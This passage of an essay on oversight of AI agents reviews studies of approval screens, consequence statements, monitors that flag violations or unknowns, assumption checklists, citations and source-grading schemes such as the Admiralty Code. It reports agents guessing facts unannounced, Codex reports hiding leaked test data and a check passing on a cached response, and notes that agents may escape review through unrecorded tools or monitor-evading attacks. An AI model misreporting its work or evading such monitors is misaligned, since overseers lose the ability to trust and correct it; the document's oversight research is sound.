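Kolluri and colleagues also reduce the burden. Their agent asks a person only about actions that software can't show to comply with the rules, and it can ask the person to vouch for a piece of data once. If an email contains a to-do list with ten tasks, the user can endorse the email instead of approving ten separate actions. On one benchmark, this design reduced the number of human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier system. The design offers no such shortcut for releasing confidential data,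 because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. The auditor's file would therefore still need its own approval. An endorsement also needs a consequence statement, because a user who endorses the email is in effect approving ten actions they may not have thought about.

### Why "unknown" is not "violation"

Before a consequential action, the ledger's monitor compares the projected effect with the user's restriction and returns one of three results: allowed, violation or unknown. It returns "unknown" when the record is too incomplete to tell, for example because the agent produced report.csv by running a script whose steps the recorder couldn't observe.

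The software should report unknowns as a separate result. If it treats missing evidence as safe, an agent can escape review by using a tool that leaves no record. If it treats missing evidence as a violation, reviewers will see many false accusations and start to dismiss the true ones. Reviewers should also respond differently to an unknown, denying the request if the file contains raw rows but opening the file if nobody knows what it contains.

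Hossain and colleagues tested what happens when part of the record is missing and the system blocks every unknown. Agents completed 76.7% of legitimate tasks, compared with 83% to 88% when the record was complete. The researchers suggest sending unknowns to a person and stating what evidence is missing. Such a request could read: "A script created this file, and there is no record of what it did. The agent had read the raw invoice rows beforehand." The second sentence matters because an incomplete record can still contain good grounds for suspicion.

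### What 80 reviewers did with four screens

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media to test the ledger and three other interfaces. The volunteers made 960 decisions about email and calendar work, cloud documents and purchasing, in workflows of up to 12 steps. The malicious requests were a mix of local and cumulative violations.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
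|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt: a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, user's restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger: the same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by about 31 points in total, and roughly three quarters of that drop came from giving people more facts. This part of the result is better supported, and a developer could act on it without building a ledger.

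Organizing the same facts around the consequence accounts for the rest, but the interval for that effect includes zero, so there may be no benefit or even a small harm. Legitimate approvals fell by an estimated 1.7 points after adjustment, with an interval from a 10.9-point fall to a 7.5-point rise. The ledger's clearest advantage over the log was that people decided about 5.4 seconds faster, though the interval (0.1 to 11.0 seconds) only just excludes zero. Both the ledger and the log took about twice as long as the conventional prompt, and people rated them as much more demanding.

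The study can't separate the effects of the four rules. The log condition added the user's restriction and the event history together. Quoting the restriction takes far less work to build than showing the history, and it would be very useful to know how much it helps on its own. The ledger also differed from the log in several ways, including the layout, the highlighting and the consequence statement.

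Connecting earlier steps may not have been the ledger's main benefit. The ledger lowered the rate of unsafe approvals by similar amounts for cumulative violations (from 29 of 80 with the log to 22 of 80) and for local violations, where the problem is visible in the action itself (from 10 of 40 to 7 of 40). If connecting earlier steps were the main benefit, the ledger should have helped much more with cumulative violations. The groups are too small to settle the question, but a tidier screen may help with any kind of problem. The drop was somewhat larger in 12-step workflows (from 20 of 60 to 13 of 60), where a log takes the most effort to read.

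Even when a prompt describes an action clearly, some people will approve things they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, every prompt described the action in plain language and included the data, recipient or amount involved. Still, about a third of the people who reviewed every action approved a $25 lounge pass nobody had asked for, and similar shares approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet and access to private messages. Some may have wanted these things, and others may have approved them without much thought. Stating the consequences can help people who would object if they understood the action, but it does little for those who don't read the statement or who understand the action and don't object.

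### Dependencies that run through several steps

The ledger made no difference for requests where the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. That is about the same as the ledger's overall rate, so reviewers didn't do unusually badly on these requests. With only 30 decisions in each condition, chance could easily account for the lack of improvement, but Hossain and colleagues plausibly suggest that a one-sentence consequence statement may compress a long chain too much.

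Imagine that an agent exports salaries to a spreadsheet, merges it with a staff directory, makes a chart from the result, pastes the chart into a slide deck and then asks to share the folder containing the deck. "This will share material derived from salary data" is accurate, but a reviewer who remembers the deck as a set of harmless charts may not believe it, or may not see what it has to do with the folder. A compact version of the chain would make the claim much easier to check:

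salary export → merged staff table → chart on slide 6 → deck in the shared folder

Hossain and colleagues suggest either a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation for such cases. *AgentTrails (2026)* provides some of what this requires by reconstructing a graph of which steps depended on which from an agent's time-ordered log. In its examples, the graph revealed structure that was not apparent from the log. No benchmark yet tests whether such graphs are correct, which matters a lot if people will base approvals on them.

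### When the consequence statement is wrong

Every consequence statement in the experiment was correct. In practice, software has to work out the consequence, and a wrong statement may be worse than none for a reviewer who has come to rely on these statements. If the screen describes report.csv as a file of totals, few people will open the log to check.

Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor on 120 violations and 120 matched legitimate cases. It detected 107 of the violations (89.2%), returned "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. It raised a false alarm on 5 of the legitimate cases. It detected 95.0% of local violations but 86.2% of cumulative ones, so it is weaker on the problems people most need help with. Its detection rate for cumulative violations fell to 75.0% against attacks designed to evade it and to 63.8% when the record was incomplete.

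By a rough calculation, the 7 missed violations could raise the ledger's overall unsafe approval rate from the measured 24.2% to about 28%. This assumes that reviewers approve those 7 as often as they approve legitimate requests (85.8%), because the screen gives them no reason for concern, and approve the other 113 at the measured rate. The result would still be far better than with the conventional prompt, but the ledger would lose more than 40% of its apparent advantage over the plain log. Nobody has measured how reviewers respond to wrong statements on this screen. Hossain and colleagues propose showing people deliberately wrong or incomplete statements to see whether they notice, which seems like the most important follow-up to the study.

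The monitor's tests also support quoting the user's restriction. Removing the comparison with that restriction cut detection of cumulative violations from 86.2% to 37.5% and raised false alarms from 5 to 15 in 120. Generic warnings about sensitive actions were therefore a poor substitute for checking what the user had asked for. Removing the links between files and their origins reduced detection to 60.0%.

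The same monitor can block actions without involving a person. In tests with two small open-weight models, it blocked every action it marked as a violation or unknown. Out of 120 malicious runs per model, the number with unauthorized effects fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The reductions in unauthorized effects were larger than any the screens achieved with human reviewers, although the tests used different cases.

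### Matching the approval to the executed action

The action the software runs can differ from the one a person approved, so the software must check the arguments again at execution and request new approval if anything has changed.

Payment law already has a rule of this kind. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of European Union payment rules, requires that the payer be made aware of the amount and the payee. The code that authorizes the payment is valid only for that amount and payee. For a batch of payments, the code applies to the total amount and the named payees. This would also be a sensible model for letting an agent run several actions on one approval.

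Terraform similarly lets a user save an infrastructure plan, review it and later apply exactly that plan. HashiCorp recommends this for automated systems where approval and execution may happen on different machines. Approval of the auditor's file should cover its contents as well as its name and recipient. Software can store a digital fingerprint of report.csv when the reviewer approves it and refuse to send any file that doesn't match.

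Such a check protects only what the reviewer saw and understood. It would not have saved Grigorev's database, because the agent had unpacked the production state file before he agreed to the command.

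## Showing what the agent did and assumed

A consequence statement covers what the pending action will do, but the reason for the action often depends on work the agent has already done. Suppose an agent asks to buy annual aquarium passes for a family because it calculated that they would cost less than day tickets. The reviewer can understand the purchase and still approve a mistake if the calculation is wrong.

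Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had participants ask Magentic-UI, Microsoft Research's experimental web-browsing agent, how much a family of four would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and carried on with an estimate. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

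Whether a reviewer spots the guess depends partly on how the interface displays the work. Here is roughly how four common displays would treat it:

| Display | What the reviewer sees about the youth price |
|---|---|
| Full trace | Every page, click and comment, with the guess somewhere among them |
| Flowchart | A box reading "Get ticket prices", with an arrow to "Calculate savings" |
| Text with citations | A sentence giving the total, with links to screenshots of the ticket page |
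| Checklist with assumptions | "Youth price: not found", and below it, "Assumed a youth price of $20" |

### Three studies of one agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, published in February 2026, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The first, which included the aquarium task, showed participants the full trace. They found it long, repetitive, and hard to pick up again after doing something else. Some also dismissed their doubts. One saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

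The second study compared the other three displays. Participants saw a finished task, could consult its full trace, and said whether the answer was correct.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 s |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Checklist with assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

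People were best at spotting wrong answers when they used the checklist, and it didn't make them reject right ones. But each display came with its own three tasks, so the errors shown with the checklist may have been easier to spot. People also spent about a third longer with the checklist and turned to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. That extra reading may explain some of the checklist's advantage.

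In the third study, twelve new people judged a balanced set of eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the old trace for four answers and, for the other four, a new interface that put a checklist of requirements beside the trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it brought up the relevant text and screenshot.

When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one (g = −0.65). The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true effect could be zero. Accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1% (g = 0.18). The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that accuracy rose only because they rejected two right answers with the old interface and none with the new one.

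Their confidence changed more. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the old interface and 4.8 with the new one (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). When they accepted a right one, it was 5.0 with the old interface and 4.7 with the new one. Low confidence was therefore a sign of a possible error with the old interface, but not with the new one. The samples are small, but losing that sign could matter a great deal in an organization where people ask for a second opinion only when they feel unsure.

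The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers filled in the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete got a tick. A real system that relied on the agent's account would make the same mistake.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But a reasonable process is weak evidence when the mistake is inside one of the steps. In the aquarium task, the plan to find the prices, multiply by four visits and compare was fine. Guessing a price doesn't change that plan, but a $5 error in one child's ticket makes the savings wrong by $20.

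Today's agents nearly always produce a sensible-looking plan. If 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones come with such a plan, seeing one should barely change a reviewer's mind. The flowchart draws attention to the plan, which may be why it did worst. Visible evidence can mislead in a similar way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of, and *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts over-trusted wrong answers that came with helpful-looking visualizations. (Reasoning traces have a related weakness, since they can read as arguments for the answer.)

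Flowcharts can work well when the mistake is in the plan itself. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, tested Trace2Flow, which turns a finished run into a diagram whose steps the user can open. Twenty people judged whether an agent had completed office tasks correctly. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram (65%) and in 7 of 23 without it (30%). The improvement depended on the type of error:

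| Error | Correct without diagram | Correct with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The agent never wrote the non-fiction books to their own sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the old reviews but didn't use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as a European location | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

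In the second case, people could see that the diagram had branches for two sheets and none for the third. But no diagram of the steps could show that a place in a CV didn't exist. The guessed youth price is another error that such a diagram couldn't show.

The Trace2Flow study suggests that people catch more mistakes when they compare sources, such as the original instruction and the output. Participants who looked only at the output were right in 1 session of 10. Those who compared sources were right in 17 of 23, and in 11 of 13 when they also had the diagram. However, every case contained an error, so a person who called everything wrong would have scored 100%, and the comparison interface was a chat window with a progress list rather than a full trace. People who compare sources may also be more careful in general. Even so, a display can make the comparison easy by putting the instruction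 next to the result.

### When people bother to check

One explanation for all this is that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to lose. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, set out this account at a time when most studies had found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance. They argued that in those studies, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. A simple inequality captures the idea. A person will tend to check when

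$$c < p \times d \times L$$

where *c* is the cost of checking, *p* is how likely the person thinks an error is, *d* is the chance that checking would reveal it, and *L* is the loss if it goes through. (This is a simplification, and nobody works it out consciously.)

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some people, it also highlighted its path through the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance because following the path was much easier than solving the maze. Replacing the highlighting with written directions ("left, up, right, up") made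 checking harder, and people overrelied more. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them more money.

The inequality helps explain the results for agents. A long trace makes *c* large. A reasonable-looking process or a row of green ticks makes *p* seem small, so people may stop checking even after a better display has made checking easier. *L* was close to zero for the testers in Anthropic's experiment because they had nothing of their own to lose.

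The mazes were a favorable case, because anyone who followed a wrong path would see it cross a wall. An explanation of an agent's work can repeat the agent's mistake, and then it is easy to read but doesn't reveal the mistake. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. The researchers gave 162 people answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation from a language model that had been told to justify the answer.

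| Material for checking | Time per answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | about 26% | about 91% | 85.7% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | about 19% | about 84% | 83.1% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | about 60% | about 98% | 80.8% |

The two acceptance rates are estimates calculated from the accuracy and overall acceptance that Irons and colleagues report. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the kinds of errors people made differed greatly. People with the AI explanation decided fastest and accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the full article. The explanation let them skip forming their own view, while people given the three paragraphs still had to form one but didn't have to search for the relevant passage. When an answer drew on several parts of an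 article, people were most accurate with the full text, probably because the three paragraphs sometimes left out information they needed.

Other recent studies also suggest that easier access to evidence is not enough. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while getting answers from a chatbot, yet overreliance persisted. Some checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports that a better trace viewer helped eight people answer questions about an agent's run in 90 seconds instead of 145. The questions tested whether they could find information in the trace, which is only the first step in judging whether the work was right. A display makes that judgment easier when it takes the reviewer directly to the fact that could show the agent was wrong.

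### Finding the decisions worth listing

A list of assumptions helps the person approving an action only if it includes the important ones, and the agent may not identify those as assumptions. The aquarium charges Washington residents a different price, but visitors have to tick a box to get it. Magentic-UI consistently left the box unticked and so treated the family as non-residents. For a children's museum that showed all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that the family were residents. It seems to have taken whichever path was easiest. Only two of the 12 people in the first study realized that it had assumed anything about where the family lived.

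A separate monitor can look for such decisions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests how well language models do this in software work. It has three parts, each with 100 examples. SpecGAP removes requirements from a project's documentation, and the model has to find the behavior in the code that the documentation no longer specifies. One example is a rule for scoring unanswered questions, which could change which AI model ranks first in a comparison. SilentSwap changes a program's behavior in five places without failing any of its existing tests. FeedbackTrace cuts off real coding sessions just before the user objected to a decision, and the model has to identify that decision.

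Sun and colleagues also built a tool, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, to organize the material before the model reads it. For a session, the tool links each user demand to the agent's actions and responses, groups related activities, and keeps a pointer to the original source of every item. It does this by fixed rules, without a language model, so it can't invent a step. The monitoring model then decides what deserves the user's attention. The table gives averages across the eight models in the study, on a scale from 0 to 1:

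| Test | What the model had to do | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Identify the missing requirement | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| SpecGAP | Locate the code behind it | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| SilentSwap | Explain the change in behavior | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| SilentSwap | Locate the changed code | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| FeedbackTrace | Identify the decision the user objected to | 0.42 | 0.47 |
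| FeedbackTrace | Point to the evidence for it | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The graph helped more with locating code than with understanding what had changed. On the real sessions, even the best model scored only 0.52 for identifying the decision. Three of the models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42% of the longest third, and the graph recovered about 11 points of that loss. Newer models will probably do better, but for now a list of assumptions from such a monitor is likely to have serious gaps. It shouldn't have a heading like "All assumptions", because a reviewer would reasonably think there was nothing else to check.

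No human reviewers took part in these tests, so it is unclear how much such a list improves decisions. Sun and colleagues give five examples of the monitor at work inside Codex on research tasks, which show the kind of item worth listing. In one, a model's score had improved because some of its test data had leaked into its training. In another, a check that a web service was working passed only because the software reused a saved response instead of contacting the service. Without the monitor, Codex mentioned neither problem to the user, so both work reports would have looked like successes.

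### Involving people during the work

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi et al., 2026) presents PISTA, a spreadsheet agent that pauses whenever it changes data or calculations, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, the user can ask why the agent took that step, correct that step alone, or try a different approach in a separate branch while keeping the original. The paper argues that reviewing finished work is the wrong approach, because by then later decisions have obscured the earlier ones.

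Sixteen people did one financial task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarized them. They completed 53% of the subtasks with PISTA and 50% without it. They found slightly more problems per session with PISTA (2.12 compared with 1.75), counting those the tool flagged for them. The clearest difference was in how well they understood what the agent had done and why. Their explanations included an average of 4.38 relevant points with PISTA and 2.94 without it.

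So involvement improved people's understanding of the work much more clearly than the work itself. Sabouri and colleagues see the extra trust people reported as a benefit, but one participant said that trusting PISTA more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". That is worrying because the success rate barely changed, and it resembles the result of the third Microsoft study.

People may also lose interest during a long task. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of what their assistant produced. Pausing at every step would also bring back the stream of prompts that leads people to click without reading. It seems better to involve people only at the few points where their answer would change the work. For the aquarium passes, the agent could ask "Do you live in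 Washington?" as soon as it reaches the tick box. The user can answer in a second, and the agent doesn't have to assume where they live.

A person may be able to fix a visible error during the run. In an example from *From Watching to Steering* (2026), a user opened the errors marked in red on a diagram of a long run and worked out that the agent needed permission to save its output. If the agent guesses a price, the diagram shows no error, so the agent or a monitor has to point out the guess to the user.

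PISTA also has a useful idea for approval requests that come after the work is done. If one formula changes 500 cells, the screen shows the formula and the cells it draws on instead of highlighting all 500. The reviewer can check the formula once and then look at a few unusual cells. A request to approve renaming 2,000 files could likewise show the naming rule, a few examples and any files the rule didn't fit.

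### What to list

For the aquarium passes, the part of the request that covers completed work might read as follows (the prices are invented):

- Requirements met: adult ticket and annual pass prices, both from the aquarium's website
- Requirements not met: a confirmed day-ticket price for the five-year-old
- Searched for and not found: the youth ticket price, after checking the ticket page and the membership page
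- Assumptions: a youth ticket costs $20; the family doesn't live in Washington; all four visits are at weekend prices

The list of requirements should come from the user's instruction, and ideally the user should see it before the work starts. PISTA drafts such a list and lets people add, remove or reword items. An agent that writes the list afterwards can leave out the requirements it failed to meet, perhaps without intending to mislead.

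"Not found" and "contradicted" need separate labels, just as a monitor should report unknowns separately from violations. The agent's guess at the youth price may be right, and the user could check it with a phone call. In the second Microsoft study, one participant preferred the checklist because only it showed what the agent couldn't find. The list should also show where the agent looked, since "not found" means little if the agent checked only one page.

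The agent should state how each assumption affects the decision. If the passes are $60 cheaper over four visits, day tickets become the better deal only if the youth ticket costs more than $15 less than the agent guessed. A parent can judge whether that is plausible without opening the trace. The agent should put assumptions that could reverse the decision at the top and can put the rest behind a link.

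A green tick should mean that software has matched the requirement to recorded evidence, such as a saved copy of the page showing the price. If the only support is the agent's own account, the label "the agent reports that it checked this" is more accurate. Ticked items can go last, so that the reviewer first sees anything the agent guessed, such as a price.

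## Citing and grading the sources behind each claim

Suppose the agent does find that a youth ticket to the aquarium costs $20. The price could have come from the aquarium's own ticket page, a travel blog, another agent's report or the language model's memory of its training text. "A youth ticket costs $20" reads the same in every case, so the agent has to tell the parent in its request where the price came from and how good that source is. Most AI products cite the source with a link to a web page but don't rate its quality.

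### What citations do to readers

Citations make people trust an answer more, even though few people look at them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put ten questions each to ChatGPT and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one or five. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the links were taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. Ding and colleagues report that even random links raised trust, though less than relevant ones did.

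The researchers counted a citation as checked if someone moved the mouse over it, which showed its web address. People checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10%, and 114 of the 197 people never checked one. Presumably even fewer people read the linked page. People who checked a random citation trusted the answer about as much as people trusted answers without citations (7.55 and 7.73 out of 10, a difference well within chance). So irrelevant citations seem to increase trust in an answer mainly when people don't check them. However, participants had no stake in the answers, and someone about to spend money might check more often.

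In this experiment, ChatGPT wrote each answer before software searched Google for the "relevant" links, so even those links were not the sources of the answers. An agent can likewise make a claim from memory and attach a plausible page afterwards. A citation in an approval request should point to something the agent read before it made the claim, and a log can confirm the order.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers, and more on right ones, when the answers came with sources. This is compatible with the first experiment, which measured how much people said they trusted an answer, whether or not it was right. Sources can raise trust overall and still help people tell good answers from bad ones. Kim and colleagues add that junk sources or broken links presumably wouldn't help.

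They also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained visible inconsistencies. This is a reason for agents to show conflicts between sources. If the aquarium's ticket page gives a youth price of $20 and its membership page implies $22, the agent should show both figures. Silently picking one would make the request look neater but remove a useful warning for the parent.

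Quoting the relevant words beside the claim saves the reviewer a click. In the wildlife experiment by Irons and colleagues, people caught more errors with extracts than with an AI explanation. But a quotation from a careless blog looks much like one from an official page, so the reviewer also needs to know how reliable the source is.

### The Admiralty Code

Intelligence services face this problem with every report from an informant or an intercepted signal. During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a two-part code for it, and NATO still uses a version. A letter grades the source's reliability, based on its record, and a number grades the information's credibility, meaning how likely this particular report is to be true, based partly on independent confirmation.

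| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

A B2 report comes from a source that is right most of the time. Nobody has confirmed it, but it makes sense and fits what else is known. An A5 report comes from a source with an excellent record but conflicts with other information, as when a trusted contact says a bridge is closed but this morning's photographs show traffic on it. F6 means the source is new and there is nothing to compare its report with. E5 is the worst grade, though people can easily mistake F6 for it. An F6 report may turn out to be perfectly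 good.

The officer is supposed to judge the letter and the number separately, because good sources are sometimes wrong and bad ones sometimes right. People make the same distinction without training. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) lists 77 comments by reviewers who had flagged web sources in an AI information service. One reviewer conceded that the writer was a respected politician but objected that he cited no sources. Under the code, the source might deserve a B and the claim no better than a 3.

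### How officers grade reports

Officers often don't assign the two grades independently. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, describes research by Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) on reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had any grades. Of those that did, 87% had matching pairs (A1, B2, C3 and so on). 74% were graded B2, so the grades did little to distinguish one report from another.

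Some matching between reliability and credibility grades is reasonable, since reliable sources produce more true reports. But in a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the course's answer about half the time when grading credibility, and much less often when grading reliability. A flowchart of simple questions didn't improve their grading.

Samet also points out that rating the source and the claim completely separately makes little sense. If an officer knows nothing about a report except who sent it, the source's record is the best available evidence of whether the report is true. The officer may then write B2, basing the 2 entirely on the B. A reader who sees a reliable source and a probable claim will think there are two reasons to believe the report when there is only one.

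### How readers interpret the grades

Samet tested how 37 Army captains, all near the end of an intelligence course, understood the code. Only 10 treated the two grades as independent. In one task, the captains judged which of two camps the enemy would attack. One report named the first camp and another named the second, and the captains saw only the reports' codes, such as A3 and C1. In all 100 pairs, one report had the better source and the other had the more credible information. The captains chose the report with the more credible information 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in a second session two weeks later.

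In another task, they estimated the probability that a report with a given code was true. Their average estimates were 96% for A1, 81% for B2 and 14% for E5. When the grades conflicted, the number affected their estimates much more than the letter. They gave about 75% to E1, a confirmed report from an unreliable source, and about 38% to A5, an improbable report from a completely reliable source.

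Individual captains varied widely around these averages. "Fairly reliable" meant a 40% chance of being right to one captain and 80% to another, and "possibly true" had the same range. Phrases for probability generally have this problem. Each captain's own answers weren't very consistent either. According to a later account of the two tasks, about a third of the comparisons were ambiguous or inconsistent. For example, a captain might choose the camp in the A3 report and then give C1 the higher probability.

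Half a century later, researchers with funding from Canada's defence department ran a larger test with 74 intelligence analysts, 52 of them Canadian and 22 British. They repeated it with 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each person saw six codes with no report attached. For each code, they rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with that code would be, and how likely they would be to use it. Everyone rated A1, A5, E1 and E5, plus two codes with a milder conflict, either A3 and C1 or C5 and E3.

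Better letters and better numbers both raised every rating, and by similar amounts. The number made more difference when the source was reliable. When the grades conflicted, the answer depended on the question:

| Question about the information | Analysts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Is it accurate? | E1 slightly ahead of A5; no clear difference for the milder conflicts | No clear difference |
| Is it trustworthy? | The better source ahead in all three comparisons | The better source ahead in two of three |
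| Is it informative, and would you use it? | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The word "trustworthy" drew people's attention to the source, even though the question was about the information. Only accuracy ratings predicted in every case whether people would use the information. Asking reviewers "Do you trust this?" may therefore lead them to judge the website when they should be judging the price, so it is better to ask "Is this price likely to be right?"

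The captains gave much more weight to credibility than these analysts did. One reason may be that the captains had in mind a concrete report about an attack on a camp, while the analysts saw only a code.

The researchers also asked most of the questions twice, to see whether conflicting grades made people less consistent. Earlier experiments with smaller samples had suggested that they did. The new analysis found that people were most consistent when the grades conflicted mildly, and that the analysts were least consistent when the grades matched. Much of this depends on how consistency was scored. The earlier scoring rule favored answers near the ends of the scale, which codes like A1 and E5 produce, while the new rule mildly penalizes such answers. Comparing C3 with the two strongly conflicting codes avoids this problem, and it showed a clear difference for only one of them. So it remains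 uncertain whether conflicting grades make people's judgments less consistent.

Only 62% of the analysts said they were familiar with the scales. This may be the more useful finding for approval requests, because a parent buying aquarium passes won't know the scales.

### Grading evidence in medicine

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system widely used in medicine, rates all the evidence on a question together as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Randomized trials start at high, and observational studies usually start at low. Assessors then lower the rating for specific reasons, such as a risk of bias, inconsistent results or too few patients, and can raise it for others, such as a very large effect. They grade the strength of the recommendation separately, because a treatment can be barely worth having despite good evidence that it works,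 and weak evidence can be enough to recommend one that is cheap and safe.

Readers can struggle with this notation too. In a randomized trial that Akl and colleagues published in 2007, health care consumers understood the strength of a recommendation better from symbols than from numbers. A number such as "1" can mean the best or the worst, and people who see it only occasionally won't remember which.

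An agent could borrow GRADE's practice of giving a reason for each downgrade. A parent who reads "Low confidence: the only page with this price is from 2023" knows to look for a newer page, which "Low confidence" alone would not suggest. Grading the recommendation separately from the evidence is also useful, since an agent might sensibly propose a free, cancellable booking based on one travel blog.

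### A proposal for agents

The scheme proposed here is untested. Like the Admiralty Code, it rates the source and the claim separately, but it uses short descriptions instead of letters and numbers. The first step is to separate the kinds of source an agent uses, because each is good evidence for different things.

| Source | Good evidence of | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | What software did or returned, such as a file's contents | The software may return a saved copy instead of a fresh result |
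| User's instruction | What the user wants and permits | The user may be wrong about the facts |
| Official page | The organization's own prices and rules | The page may be out of date, or a lookalike |
| Unknown web page | That somebody published the claim | The writer may have copied it, guessed it or planted it |
| Another agent's report | What that agent says it did | It may share the first agent's sources and mistakes |
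| Model memory | Common knowledge | There is no page to open, and the fact may have changed since training |

Tool output can seem more authoritative than it is. If a log shows that the agent opened a travel blog and copied "$20" from it, the log proves only that the blog listed that price, not that the aquarium charges it. In its request, the agent should grade the blog as the source and use the log only as evidence that it quoted the blog correctly.

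User instructions also need their own category, because only the user can give permission. In the auditor case, the vendor might have written in its note that the customer had already agreed to share the raw rows. Even if the vendor is reliable, that is still a claim about the user, which the software can check against what the user wrote.

A source that is good on one topic can be poor on another. The aquarium's website is an excellent source for its ticket prices but a biased one on whether it is the best day out in Seattle. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which measures problems with citations in AI search tools, scores types of source by topic, with 5 as the best. For programming, developer forums get 5, official documentation 4 (because it can lag behind practice), companies' documentation 3 and individual blogs 2. For education, official bodies and peer-reviewed research both get 5.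 These scores are the test designers' judgments, but the principle suits agents, whose software should grade each source's reliability by topic.

For the youth ticket, the descriptions might read:

- $20, from the aquarium's ticket page, opened today. The membership page gives the same price.
- $20, from a travel blog. The agent has no record of how accurate this site is, and the aquarium's site lists no youth price.
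- $20, from the model's memory. The agent found no page with a price.

In the Admiralty Code, the first claim would be roughly A2, because both pages belong to the aquarium and so don't count as separate confirmation. The second would be F3. The third has no obvious code, because the scales are meant for claims that have a source.

In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, reviewers objected to opinion pieces, partisan sites, pages in languages other than Icelandic or English, and a paywalled article. Several wanted the primary source. These comments suggest that a description of a source should also mention when the reviewer won't be able to open or read it, because a source that nobody can check is little better than none. The description should also say when the agent is citing someone else's account of a document it could have opened itself.

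### Three pages with one origin

The top credibility grade in the Admiralty Code requires confirmation by other independent sources. An agent can easily find agreement on the web because sites often copy each other. If three travel sites list a youth ticket at $20 and all took the price from the same old press release, the agent has one piece of evidence.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let *H* be the claim that the price is $20, and *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ the three pages that say so. Then:

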